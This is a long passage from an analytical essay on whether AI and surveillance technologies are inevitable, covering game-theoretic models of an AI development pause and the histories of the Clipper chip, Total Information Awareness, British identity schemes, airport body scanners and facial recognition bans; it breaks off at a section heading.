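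Silk is at least one historical case that fits such a prediction poorly. China kept the method of making it from spreading west for roughly six centuries after regular trade in that direction began, although anyone who learned the method could have grown rich. The secret eventually got out, but six centuries is a long time for a technology with quick and obvious profits, even when news traveled slowly.

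### How large and how quick is the advantage?

Barnett and colleagues illustrate their fourth premise with the example of cleaning a room. A company can give its cleaner a better vacuum, but it will still need a person in the room. A robot that works alone removes that need, and a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Barnett and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job. If so, AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that helps them, and any nation that chooses not to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind.

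Drago agrees that AI will be powerful but doubts that AI that replaces workers must win out over AI that assists them. An assistant has more potential customers than a system that only large employers buy, so its makers may learn and cut costs faster, as the makers of solar panels did. He admits that this is speculative. He also argued in October 2025 that AI agents still worked badly, but that point is dated because agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

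Barnett and colleagues are probably right about jobs where the customer cares only about price and result. But the law reserves some jobs for people. A court needs a human judge, and in most places a prescription needs a licensed person's signature. Legislatures can reserve more jobs or fewer, so the advantage of replacing workers depends partly on what they decide.

The essay gives no figures for how quickly a country without AI would fall behind, and the answer depends heavily on them. Suppose that countries with AI grow by 10 percent a year and a country without it grows by 2 percent. After five years, the country without AI has about 69 percent of the income it could have had, and after thirty years about 10 percent. If AI raises growth only to 4 percent, that country still has about 56 percent after thirty years. In the 10 percent case, a rich country could wait five years, at great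 expense, but would find it very hard to wait a generation while others went ahead. These figures leave out any military advantage, which could arrive sooner than an economic one.

### What a delay is worth

Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture is a more careful version of the idea that a ban can only delay AI. It applies only if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease".

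The condition is about research in general, so a world that banned only AI research would still meet it. Chips, mathematics and brain science would keep advancing, so a forbidden AI project would need less money and fewer people each year, and the authorities would have to watch more places to prevent it. This is a serious problem for a permanent ban, but a much smaller one for a ten-year ban.

Otherwise the conjecture does little to support Mechanize's argument. Barnett and colleagues write that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, regardless of what we choose now. Bostrom leaves the order open. He says that research funding can bring some capabilities forward, and that the consequences of having them all may depend on which came first. Someone who accepts his conjecture can still think it matters enormously whether people learn to control very capable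 AI before they build it.

*Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technological determinist, answers Mechanize's stream metaphor by pointing out that water runs downhill, but some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. The essay also treats the end of the British Empire as inevitable, but contrasts Canada and Australia, which became independent slowly and peacefully, with India, whose independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. *human agency at stake* reaches a similar conclusion from the political left. It accepts that automation is inevitable but argues that people can still decide who owns it and who benefits.

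Drago asks why a company would recruit people for a cause that will succeed without them. He calls the doctrine "technocalvinism", after John Calvin, who taught that God has already decided who will be saved but still preached to convert people. Barnett and colleagues want to hasten automation because they expect it to bring medical cures and great wealth, and this would bring them sooner. That is a consistent answer, but it undermines their conclusion. If bringing automation forward by five years is worth devoting a career to, then a law that delays it by five years also has a large effect, for better or worse. They therefore can't dismiss a proposed ban on the grounds that it would only change the timing.

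### Two versions of the race

Everyone might prefer a pause and still not get one, because under competitive selection a group that stops alone loses out to its rivals. Whether AI developers are in that position depends on what each stands to gain.

Two developers (companies or countries) must each decide whether to pause or go ahead without knowing the other's choice. In the first version, each gets 3 if both pause and 1 if both go ahead. If only one goes ahead, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In the second version, each gets 4 if both pause, and a developer that goes ahead alone gets only 3, perhaps because it cannot fully control what it has built. The table shows one developer's payoffs.

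| What the other developer does | First version: pause | First version: go ahead | Second version: pause | Second version: go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Goes ahead | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first version, each developer does better by going ahead, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the other goes ahead. Both therefore go ahead and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

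The second version is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. The best choice depends on the probability *p* that the other developer will pause. Pausing is worth 4*p* on average, and going ahead is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so pausing is better only when *p* is above 50 percent. Each developer will therefore do what it expects the other to do, which can lead to both pausing or both racing.

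Which version describes AI depends first on what a developer gets by winning alone. People who expect the winner to have a safe and obedient system will think the first version applies, while those who think the winner might lose control of the system, or start a war by getting it, will think the second does. Barnett and colleagues describe the gains from AI at length but don't discuss losing control of it, so they have not shown that the first version applies.

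The law can also change the payoffs. Suppose that in the first version a government imposes a penalty worth 2 on any developer that goes ahead. Going ahead now brings 2 instead of 4 if the other developer pauses, and −1 instead of 1 if it doesn't, so pausing is better whatever the other does. The essay calls economic incentives "unavoidable", but governments create some of them. A government can impose such a penalty on companies in its own territory, but nobody has that power over countries. Bostrom notes that a world with a single highest authority, which he calls a singleton, could end arms races but might also increase some risks.

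Repetition also makes a pause easier to sustain. Suppose that the two developers play the first version repeatedly, and that each pauses until the other goes ahead and then never pauses again. Let *d* be the chance, after each round, that another round follows. Pausing throughout is worth 3/(1 − *d*), while breaking the pause is worth 4 at once and 1 in every later round, or 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Pausing is at least as good once *d* reaches one third. But if the first developer to go ahead gains a lead that nobody can ever reverse, there is no later round in which to punish it, so it matters a great deal whether the advantage from AI is quick and permanent or merely large.

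A pause gets harder as the number of developers grows. In the second version, suppose that one developer going ahead ruins the pause for everyone, and that each rival is 90 percent likely to pause, independently of the others. With six rivals, the chance that all of them pause is 53 percent, so pausing is still the better choice. With seven, the chance falls to 48 percent, and going ahead becomes the better choice. Inspections could raise these probabilities, and large training runs need many specialized chips, which are easier to track than ideas. Mechanize's founders assume that humanity will stay about as bad at coordinating as it is now. Coordination could improve, though perhaps not before capable AI arrives.

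### Does the belief fulfil itself?

In the first version of the race, a developer's beliefs about what the other will do make no difference, because going ahead is the better choice even if the other is certain to pause. In the second version, those beliefs can decide the outcome. A developer who thinks the other is 60 percent likely to pause expects 2.4 from pausing and 2.2 from going ahead. If talk of an unstoppable race lowers that estimate to 40 percent, the developer expects 1.6 from pausing and 1.8 from going ahead, and so joins the race even though the technology and its rewards are the same.

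Some people have reason to encourage such talk. *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* observes that venture capitalists want to hear confident predictions of this kind in sales pitches, and so does the National Science Foundation, which funds American research. It is harder to show that the talk changes what anyone does. Two recent studies address closely related questions but don't settle this one.

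Leach analyzed 15 hours of testimony from the six Senate hearings on AI oversight, grouping short passages by the understanding of AI they expressed. Inevitability was one of three common themes, along with AI's enormous benefits and the need for America to stay ahead. Altman described OpenAI's choice as either giving people time to come to grips with the technology or building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. He never called AI inevitable, but he did not mention the option of not building it. Leach argues that this way of thinking led Senator Blumenthal to conclude that Congress would not slow AI or meaningfully shape it.

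Her evidence for that last step is thin. She is the study's only author, describes no second coder, and offers representative passages without counting how often each theme appeared. She reports 21 witnesses in one place and 16 in another, though her list has 21 names. More importantly, she did not test whether the testimony changed any senator's mind. Blumenthal said he doubted a pause would happen because companies were in a gold rush with hardly any rules. About six weeks later, he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring a license for companies that develop the most advanced models. He evidently thought that Congress could shape AI even if it could not pause it.

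The other study concerns distributed acoustic sensing, a little-known surveillance technology that uses ordinary fiber-optic cables to detect vibrations from traffic, leaking pipes or footsteps. For *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing*, Dalgleish, Mestre and colleagues (2026) brought together 48 people who lived near a cable between Southampton and London. The panel met for three workshops in May and June 2025, about 11 hours in all, to discuss what researchers should study first. A few participants felt powerless about technology in general, and one said, "you can't stop it anyway."

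Surveillance provoked some of the strongest reactions on the panel, yet participants rarely chose it as a research priority. Dalgleish and colleagues think a sense of inevitability contributed to this, because some participants saw more surveillance as already on its way. They also offer a simpler explanation, that participants may have thought making surveillance a "priority" meant helping to develop it, when it could also have meant studying safeguards. The final vote favors the simpler explanation. Governance and costs received 19 votes, more than any other theme, and people who had given up would be unlikely to ask for some of the ideas behind those votes, such as monitoring and regulating the technology as it develops.

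The panel was small and underrepresented people from lower social grades and, in Hampshire, ethnic minorities. The researchers quoted participants' fatalistic remarks but did not measure how many people shared the feeling or whether those people voted differently from the others.

One reply to the idea of self-fulfilling belief is that people think AI is unstoppable because they have looked at the incentives. *The inevitability fetish* accuses people on the political left of echoing the powerful when they call AI inevitable. A response to it points out that capable models are already free to download and that one person built OpenClaw, an AI agent that became famous in early 2026. Like Dally's remark about the genie, these points apply to models already released, and the belief that the next model is inevitable could still rest on repetition rather than evidence.

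An experiment could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could give legislators or voters the same facts about AI, tell a randomly chosen half of them that its arrival is unavoidable, and then ask everyone which laws they would support. If the two halves gave the same answers, talk of inevitability would probably be a result of the race and not one of its causes.

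## What happened to government surveillance programs that met strong resistance?

Public resistance ended the Clipper chip, Total Information Awareness and Britain's identity register in their planned form, and it helped force a redesign of the body scanners in American airports. It was less successful at stopping governments from pursuing the same aims. Encryption without a government key became common, but research from Total Information Awareness moved to intelligence agencies, and British ministers proposed a new national identity scheme fifteen years after Parliament abolished the old one.

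### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T was planning to sell a device that encrypted telephone calls, so that anyone tapping the line would hear only noise. The FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, worried that the device would also prevent police with a valid warrant from listening. The NSA therefore designed an encryption chip called Clipper that gave the government a way to listen, and AT&T agreed to use it.

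President Bill Clinton set out the policy on April 15, 1993, in the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-5* (1993). The next day, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced a "voluntary program" to make telephone calls more private while meeting the needs of law enforcement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, objected that officials had chosen the chip before hearing any public comment (EFF, 1993). The group expected officials to use their leverage to get every telephone equipment maker to adopt the chip.

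Clipper relied on key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the key that unlocks encrypted messages. A call would work like this:

1. The two devices agreed on a new secret key for the call, and their chips used it to scramble and unscramble the speech.
2. Each chip also sent a short block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the chip's serial number and a copy of the call's key, locked with a second key that never left the chip.
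3. The government held a copy of that second key in two parts, one at the Commerce Department's standards institute and the other at the Treasury. Neither part was any use alone.
4. Police with legal authority for a wiretap read the serial number, obtained both parts, rebuilt the chip's key and used it to unlock the key for the call.

The NSA kept the chip's encryption method secret, so most cryptographers could not check it. A few outside experts examined it at the government's invitation and found no weakness. Critics' other objections were that thieves or spies might gain access to the stored keys, and that criminals could buy a different product or use PGP, a free email encryption program that Phil Zimmermann had released in 1991. They also argued that foreign customers were unlikely to buy American equipment if the U.S. government held the keys.

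The standards institute received about 320 comments on the proposal, almost all hostile, and adopted it anyway in February 1994. In a Time/CNN poll that year, 80 percent of respondents opposed the chip after hearing a description of it. The White House was already promising to work with industry on improving the chip, key-escrow software and alternatives.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, then found a flaw in the access field. To prevent users from leaving the field out, a receiving chip would not decrypt a call unless the field passed a check. The check used a 16-bit number, which has 65,536 possible values, so about one random field in 65,536 would pass. Blaze could test a field in about 38 thousandths of a second, so he needed about 42 minutes on average to find a false one that worked. Anyone who sent a false field that passed would get the NSA's encryption while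 leaving the police with a useless key.

Few people would wait 42 minutes to make a phone call, and Blaze had not broken the encryption itself. But his result made the front page of *The New York Times* in June 1994 and gave people good reason to doubt a design that outsiders could not fully inspect.

Clipper was defunct by 1996, though no court ruling or act of Congress had ended it. Adoption was voluntary, and the Justice Department was the only large buyer of phones with the chip. The institute formally withdrew the standard in 2015. The administration also tried software versions of the same idea, offering to relax export controls for companies that arranged for a third party to hold keys. In September 1997, the House Commerce Committee voted 35 to 16 against an amendment that would have required encryption products sold in the United States to give police quick access. The administration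 lifted most of its export limits in January 2000.

Mechanize's founders cite Clipper as a failed attempt to contain strong encryption. On this reading, one of the world's most capable intelligence agencies could only delay encryption, as a determinist would expect. But Clipper was also a surveillance technology. Although the White House, the FBI and the NSA supported it, it failed because companies, engineers and customers refused it, as a constructivist would expect. Both readings fit the events because they concern different outcomes, the spread of encryption and the failure of the government's plan to hold a key to it.

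The 1997 vote is a reason to doubt that the outcome was inevitable. Congress could not have recalled PGP, but it could have required escrow in the phones and web browsers that most people used. Competition also helped people refuse the surveillance technology, because American companies expected to lose foreign sales if they built in a government key. Allan Dafoe's theory of competitive selection is often used to explain the opposite, why people cannot refuse a technology.

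Clipper was stopped, and three decades later American law still does not require makers of encryption to keep a key for the government. But the government pursued part of Clipper's purpose by other means. In October 1994 Congress required telephone companies to build networks that police could tap, though it did not require them to decrypt messages if they had no key. Documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013 described an NSA program that cost about $250 million a year and included covertly influencing commercial products so that the agency could read encrypted traffic.

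### Total Information Awareness

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, investigators found that American agencies had failed to combine the information they each held about the hijackers. In January 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, created an office to develop tools for combining such information. John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser, ran the office. A jury had convicted him in 1990 over the Iran-Contra affair, a secret scheme to sell arms to Iran and fund rebels in Nicaragua, but an appeals court overturned the convictions.

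The office's main program, Total Information Awareness (TIA), was based on the idea that terrorists leave records when they prepare an attack. They might apply for visas, rent rooms, buy plane tickets and order chemicals. Analysts would imagine possible attacks and work out which transactions each would require. Software would then search government and commercial databases for people whose records fitted the pattern. Related projects aimed to recognize people from a distance by their faces or their walk, and to translate foreign speech and text. DARPA said it was testing its tools on invented data and on information that agencies could already lawfully use. It had a prototype network linking intelligence agencies but had not built the nationwide search.

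Computer scientists warned that such a search would produce too many false alarms. In a hypothetical population of 300 million people that includes 1,000 terrorists, software might flag 99 percent of the terrorists and only 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would correctly flag 990 people and wrongly flag about 300,000, so about one flagged person in 300 would be a terrorist. An analyst could narrow the list with other evidence, but investigators would still have to look into many innocent people.

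Opinion turned against TIA in November 2002, after *The New York Times* reported on the program and *Times* columnist William Safire attacked it under the headline "You Are a Suspect". The office's logo, an eye on top of a pyramid looking over the globe, made matters worse. Civil-liberties groups on the left and right joined the opposition. Senator Ron Wyden then won an amendment that threatened to cut off TIA's funding unless the administration explained the program to Congress. The amendment, which became law in February 2003, also restricted any use of the system on Americans without congressional approval. DARPA delivered its report in May and renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness.

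In July, senators publicized another of the office's projects, a market in which traders could bet on political events in the Middle East, possibly including assassinations and terrorist attacks. The Pentagon canceled it within a day or so, and Poindexter left in August. The defense appropriations act for 2004, which President George W. Bush signed on September 30, 2003, forbade spending on Terrorism Information Awareness. Congress closed Poindexter's office in the accompanying report.

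The same act still allowed spending on "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which a classified annex described. These tools could be used only for lawful military operations abroad and for foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. Congress also let DARPA openly keep a few projects, including war games and language software. The public record therefore shows that Congress ended the program but knowingly preserved some of its parts.

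The rest of the evidence comes from journalists. In February 2004 the Associated Press reported that much of the data-mining research had survived, while work on tools to protect privacy had ended. Two years later, Shane Harris, drawing on documents and people familiar with the work, reported in *National Journal* that two central components had moved to a research group housed at the NSA. The prototype network became "Basketball", and Genoa II, a set of tools to help analysts reason together, became "Topsail". At a public hearing in 2006, Wyden asked whether TIA projects had moved to intelligence agencies. General Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, offered to answer in closed session.

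These reports are good evidence that research and software continued, but not that anyone ran the nationwide search of Americans' commercial records. The NSA began its bulk collection of telephone records in October 2001, before Poindexter's office existed, so that program cannot have been a relocated version of TIA, although some writers have treated it as one. The agency could still have used similar tools on the records. The Department of Homeland Security separately developed a data-mining system called ADVISE, but dropped it in 2007 after reviews found that staff had tested it on real people's information without the required privacy checks.

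DARPA's program was stopped, and its office has stayed closed, but parts of its research moved to the intelligence agencies. Nobody outside government can say with confidence how long the limits on the transferred tools held, because those agencies work in secret. If the Associated Press was right that the privacy research was dropped, opponents also lost one of the parts of the program they would most have wanted to keep.

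### British identity cards and the destroyed register

Britain abolished its wartime identity cards in 1952. Tony Blair's Labour government revived the idea after 2001, presenting cards as a defense against terrorism, illegal working and identity fraud. The Identity Cards Act 2006 created both a card and a National Identity Register. The register could hold about 50 kinds of information on each person, including fingerprints and past addresses, and a log of each time someone checked that person's identity. The government planned to add most people to the register when they applied for a passport.

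The log worried opponents more than the card did, because it could show where people had opened bank accounts or sought services. NO2ID, a campaign group founded in 2004, focused its case on the database. Researchers at the London School of Economics estimated in 2005 that the scheme would cost between £10.6 billion and £19.2 billion over ten years, while the government's figure was about £6 billion. In polls, public support for the cards fell from roughly 80 percent in 2004 to about half by the end of 2006. In October 2007 the tax authority lost two disks containing details of 25 million people, which made it harder to trust the government with a larger database.

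British citizens first got identity cards in late 2009, starting in Manchester, at £30 each. Only about 15,000 people had one when Labour lost power in May 2010. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats had both campaigned against the scheme, and their coalition passed the Identity Documents Act 2010, which canceled the cards without refunds and required the government to destroy the register. In February 2011 a Home Office minister, Damian Green, helped shred the register's hard disks.

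Foreign residents did not benefit from the repeal. The government had begun issuing them biometric cards in 2008 under a separate law, and it kept doing so until it replaced the cards with online immigration records in 2024. The scheme was therefore stopped for citizens but only narrowed for the population as a whole, and most of the people still under the obligation could not vote in a general election. Langdon Winner accused constructivists of overlooking this kind of difference in power.

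### The digital identity plan of 2025

On September 26, 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced a second national scheme. According to *New digital ID scheme to be rolled out across UK*, citizens and legal residents would hold a free digital ID on their phones, containing their name, date of birth, nationality or residency status and photograph. Nobody would have to carry it, but by the end of the Parliament, which could last until 2029, everyone would need it to prove their right to work. The government hoped the scheme would deter illegal migration and eventually simplify access to childcare, welfare and tax records.

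The digital ID plan had several weaknesses unrelated to privacy. Dunlop and Rutter note in *Andy Burnham’s ID card surprise is very unsurprising* that officials developed it in secret, and that it had no budget and was not in Labour's manifesto. Employers already had to check workers' documents, and ministers never explained why employers who ignored paper documents would check digital ones.

Opposition to the digital ID plan grew quickly. UK Human Rights Blog's *Digital ID scrapped and ECHR jurisdiction in the Court of Appeal* (2026) quotes Amnesty International UK's warning of "new risks of discrimination", including in policing. A petition against the plan gathered 2.98 million signatures, according to *Mandatory to manageable* (2026), a report by the Home Affairs Committee, a cross-party group of MPs. David Crack, who chairs an association of digital verification professionals, told the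 committee that the plan's announcement had "poisoned the well". The committee also found that public support for digital ID fell from 53 percent in November 2024 to 31 percent in September 2025, though the announcement may not explain the whole fall because the polls were ten months apart.

In January 2026 the government dropped the requirement to use the digital ID for work checks. Full Fact's *Is Labour on track to introduce mandatory digital IDs* (2026) records that other digital proof, including biometric passports, would also be accepted. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) supported making the ID voluntary but found its design, cost and scope uncertain. The official budget watchdog had estimated the cost at £1.8 billion over three years. Ministers disputed the figure but had no estimate of their own.

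Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer on July 20, 2026, canceled what was left of the digital ID scheme. He had worked on the earlier identity cards as a junior minister, and days after Starmer announced the new plan, he warned that it could take a great deal of time and come to nothing. *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme* (Bruce, 2026) reported that a spokesperson promised to spend the money and time on priorities such as the cost of living. Dunlop and Rutter point out that nobody had funded the scheme, so there was no money to redirect. They also note that technical work had not started, so Burnham stopped it "before the point of no return". Based on Thomas Hughes's idea of technological momentum, we would expect cancellation to be easy at that stage.

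The government had planned a Digital Access to Services Bill, but Burnham dropped the scheme before Parliament could pass the bill. Because no law settled the matter, a later prime minister could propose the scheme again. A new scheme was also possible after 2010, because the Identity Documents Act canceled the cards and had the data destroyed but did not forbid a replacement.

Digital identification itself is still spreading. Employers must still carry out right-to-work checks (AFP, *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme*, 2026), and Dunlop and Rutter expect those checks to become digital. Private verification companies already performed about 5 million of them a year. The government is also continuing with One Login, a single account for public services, and apparently with a phone wallet for official documents. In September 2026, Burt's *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working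 digital ID sector, future plans* reported that certified private verification was close to becoming mandatory. That month, pubs and shops in England and Wales gained permission to accept digital ID as proof of age. Big Brother Watch (2026), a privacy group, said it was helpful to have several ways to prove one's identity, but worried about what digital ID might become in practice.

*Managing digital identity*, a report by Britain's National Audit Office, explains why the question of digital identity will return. Public services use different numbers for the same person, and people still need a convenient way to prove who they are online. The audit office also found that in countries without a history of compulsory identity systems, digital identity succeeds when people find it useful.

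As of late 2026, the compulsory government ID has been stopped, and identity checks continue in a redesigned form that accepts several documents and uses several suppliers. Private companies may take over some of the ID's function, but they were already doing this work before Starmer announced the scheme, so its failure did not create their market. In both 2010 and 2026, citizens avoided a single, compulsory, state-issued identity. They could still lose some of that freedom if digital checks become the only practical way to get a job. The Home Affairs Committee warned that 5.2 percent of working-age people in England and Wales have no valid passport and might struggle to pass such checks without help.

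### Airport body scanners

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began testing body scanners in 2007 because metal detectors cannot find plastic explosives or ceramic knives. It used millimeter-wave scanners, which bounced radio waves off the body, and backscatter scanners, which used weak X-rays. Both produced a detailed image of the passenger's body under clothing, and an officer in a separate room examined the image for hidden objects. The TSA blurred faces and said that airport machines did not save the images.

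On Christmas Day 2009, a passenger on a flight to Detroit tried to detonate explosives hidden in his underwear. The TSA then sped up its purchases of body scanners and in 2010 made them a standard part of screening. Passengers could refuse the scan, but from that autumn those who did faced a much more intrusive pat-down. A traveler in San Diego became famous for a recording in which he warned an officer not to touch his groin. The same month, the website Gizmodo published images from a scanner at a Florida courthouse, where US marshals had stored about 35,000 images. The courthouse scanner was a different model from those in airports, but the stored images showed that a government agency could keep such pictures.

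Most Americans never turned against the scanners. In a CBS News poll in November 2010, 81 percent of respondents thought airports should use them. The objections came from a minority who disliked the images, the pat-downs or the X-rays, and the TSA could address the complaints about images while still searching passengers.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and campaign group, sued to suspend the program. On July 15, 2011, a federal appeals court in Washington rejected the group's argument that the scanners violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. However, the judges found that the TSA should have asked for public comment before imposing the scanners on so many people. They ordered the agency to seek comment promptly but allowed scanning to continue. The TSA took until March 2016 to issue its final rule.

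Five days after the ruling, the TSA announced new software for its millimeter-wave machines. The software examined the scan automatically and displayed the same generic human outline for every passenger, with a box over any area that needed a closer look. Passengers could see the screen, and the agency no longer needed an officer in a separate room. The TSA had been testing the software in airports since February, so the ruling cannot have prompted the work, though the lawsuit may have added pressure.

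Congress made the change compulsory in a law that President Barack Obama signed in February 2012. The law required every airport body scanner to use such software by June 1 of that year, with a possible one-year extension. Rapiscan, which made the backscatter machines, could not produce working software in time. In January 2013 the TSA ended that part of the company's contract, and by the end of May it had removed the last 174 backscatter machines from airports. The TSA could enforce the law and still use body scanners because another company already sold one that complied.

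By 2014 the TSA had passed on about 150 of the scanners to jails, prisons and sheriffs' offices, where the law on airport scanners did not apply and the people being scanned had little power to object.

The TSA redesigned body scanning in airports and stopped using backscatter machines there, though some of their use moved to jails. The generic body outline has remained in use for more than thirteen years. But in December 2015 the TSA gave itself the power to require a scan for some passengers who asked for a pat-down instead. The software that produces the outline also required officers to press a button marking each passenger as male or female before the scan, and the machines often raised false alarms for transgender travelers. In 2022 the TSA announced a replacement that did not need the button.

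## What happened after governments banned facial recognition?

Police and companies use facial recognition for three purposes, and most bans cover only some of them. The software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to another. It reports a match if the two are closer than a threshold chosen by the operator.

- **Verification** compares one face with one stored image, as when a phone unlocks for its owner.
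- **Searching after the event** compares a still image, perhaps from a shop's camera, with a database of mugshots or driver's license photos. An officer then chooses among the likeliest candidates.
- **Live scanning** compares everyone who passes a camera with a watch list and alerts police while the person is still nearby.

Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, so a stranger who tries will almost never unlock it. A search of 5 million license photos produces about five wrong candidates. A camera that scans 50,000 people in a day and checks each against a watch list of 1,000 makes 50 million comparisons and raises about 50 false alarms. A stricter threshold for a match would reduce these errors, but the software would miss more of the people police are looking for.

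American police routinely use facial recognition to search for suspects after a crime, but they have mostly avoided scanning faces on live cameras, even where no law forbids it. NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) attributes this to fear of a backlash over privacy. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, reports that police in Tampa, Florida, scanned a busy neighborhood in 2001, but their logs showed that the system had not identified a single person in the police database. He adds that Chicago and Detroit later paid for similar technology and never switched it on. The software improved for two decades, but hardly any American city used it to scan its streets live. Stanley works for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against live scanning, but his examples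 are hard to reconcile with the claim that a working surveillance tool must come into wide use.

### What San Francisco, Boston and Portland forbade

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. Aaron Peskin, who sponsored the ordinance, argued in the fact sheet *“Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance” & Facial Recognition Ban* that the software was prone to misidentify women and people of color. The ban had little immediate effect on the police because, as MIT Technology Review noted, they were not using the technology.

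San Francisco's ordinance forbids city departments to obtain, keep, access or use facial recognition, or any information that comes from it. A department that receives a result it did not ask for does not break the law if it discloses this in an annual report. The ban does not cover federally regulated parts of the airport and port. According to Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*, the ban also left businesses and individuals free to use facial recognition, and police free to use footage from private cameras. In December 2019 the city's supervisors limited the ban to city-issued software and devices, and let departments own phones with built-in facial recognition as long as nobody used that feature.

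Boston followed with a ban in June 2020. Its ordinance also bars officials from having someone else use the technology for them. Police may still use evidence from another party's facial recognition in a particular criminal case, as long as nobody in Boston's government requested it.

Portland, Oregon, went furthest. In September 2020 it passed one ordinance that banned city bureaus from using facial recognition and another that banned private businesses from using it in places open to the public, such as shops, restaurants and hotels. People could still use it to unlock their own phones. Few places have copied the ban on businesses. In November 2026, S.T.O.P., a privacy group in New York City, was still asking the city council there to pass a similar one.

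### Virginia and New Orleans reverse their bans

About 18 American cities had banned police use of facial recognition by the end of 2020 and five more did so in 2021, but none did in 2022 or 2023, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. Much of the support for the bans had come from the reaction to a Minneapolis police officer's murder of George Floyd in May 2020, but two years later politicians were more worried about crime.

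In July 2022, Virginia replaced its year-old complete ban on local police use of facial recognition with a narrower one. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) attributed the wider retreat from bans to rising crime and lobbying by the companies that make the software. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States* described Virginia's new rules as mostly subjective guidelines that allow broad police use. That description is fair for searches after a crime, but Virginia still forbids live scanning.

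New Orleans's council passed its ban unanimously in December 2020. Mills (2025) reports in *New Orleans Police Continue Using Facial Recognition Despite City Restrictions* that police there had used the technology since at least 2018, so the ban, unlike San Francisco's, required police to give up a tool they already used. By May 2022 the police superintendent was asking the council to repeal the ban. Reuters reported that homicides over two years were 67 percent higher than in the two years before.

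The rise in homicides doesn't show that the ban did harm, because it began before the ban and homicides also rose sharply in cities without one. But the ban was rolled back after a visible loss, as we would expect from Dafoe's theory of competitive selection, even though nobody had shown that the ban caused the loss.

The council loosened the ban that July. Police could now use facial recognition to look for specific suspects in violent crimes, but not as a general "surveillance tool". They had to send each image to a state center in Baton Rouge, where two trained examiners had to agree on a match. Police also had to report each search to the council afterward. By May 2025, police records showed only one case in which this procedure had helped lead to an arrest.

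### San Francisco's voters make exceptions

San Francisco kept its ban on facial recognition but weakened its rules on other police surveillance. Proposition E, a ballot measure backed by Mayor London Breed, passed in March 2024 with 60 percent of the vote. Police previously needed the supervisors' approval before using a new surveillance technology. They may now use one for up to a year before submitting a policy for it, and may keep using it after that unless the supervisors vote against it.

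Lawyers disagreed about how Proposition E affected San Francisco's facial recognition ban. Before the vote, the local news site Mission Local reported that the City Attorney's Office expected the measure to create a loophole. Matt Cagle of the ACLU told *WIRED* that the ban remained in place. In *Implementation of Proposition E* (2024), Deputy City Attorney Cabrera advised officials that police drones used in vehicle pursuits are exempt from the city's surveillance ordinance, including its prohibition on facial recognition.

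Both sides were partly right. The ban still covers a detective searching a database from a city computer, but it no longer covers a drone following a fleeing car. This gap in the law is not evidence that police have put facial recognition on a drone.

### Asking the police next door

Bans can fail without anyone repealing them. MacMillan (2024), reporting for *The Washington Post*, used police records to show that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked other agencies to run facial recognition searches for them. San Francisco police admitted to five requests, none of which produced a match. A police spokesman said the requests broke the ordinance, but the city did not penalize the department.

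Austin's ban, passed in June 2020, covers both facial recognition and "information obtained" from it. Yet between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers received at least 13 sets of facial recognition results from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away. Leander had a contract with Clearview AI, whose database holds billions of photographs taken from the internet. In at least six cases, the Austin officers had explicitly asked for the search. One detective wrote that the robbery unit had recommended a Leander officer. After receiving another set of photos, an Austin officer replied, "That's him!" Prosecutors later charged the man with aggravated assault.

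EFF had warned that unless a city also bans information derived from facial recognition, its employees will ask others to use the technology for them. Austin had banned such information, which shows that a well-drafted law was not enough. In Massachusetts, some police chiefs interpreted their local bans as allowing outside help. But The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) quotes Chad Marlow of the ACLU on Northampton's ban: "There are no carve-outs in the law." In 2020, Pittsburgh councilman Ricky Burgess told colleagues that their ban was "window dressing" because the city's police could use the state's system.

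These searches are clear cases of displacement, but the known numbers are small. New York's police, who were under no ban, handled 9,850 requests for facial recognition searches in 2019. At the same rate per resident, Austin's police would have made more than 1,000 a year. Austin's thirteen known searches in twenty months are a minimum, since officers rarely mention facial recognition in their reports and prosecutors in most places don't have to disclose it. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, Austin would have been using the technology far less per resident than New York. Asking a neighboring department to run a search is slower than running it in-house, and the request may leave an email that a reporter can obtain.

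Federal agencies could make such favors unnecessary. Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, reported a Department of Homeland Security plan to give local police the app that federal immigration agents use. San Francisco's ban applies to city-issued software and devices, so it is unclear whether it would cover an officer using a federal phone.

### The private cameras of New Orleans

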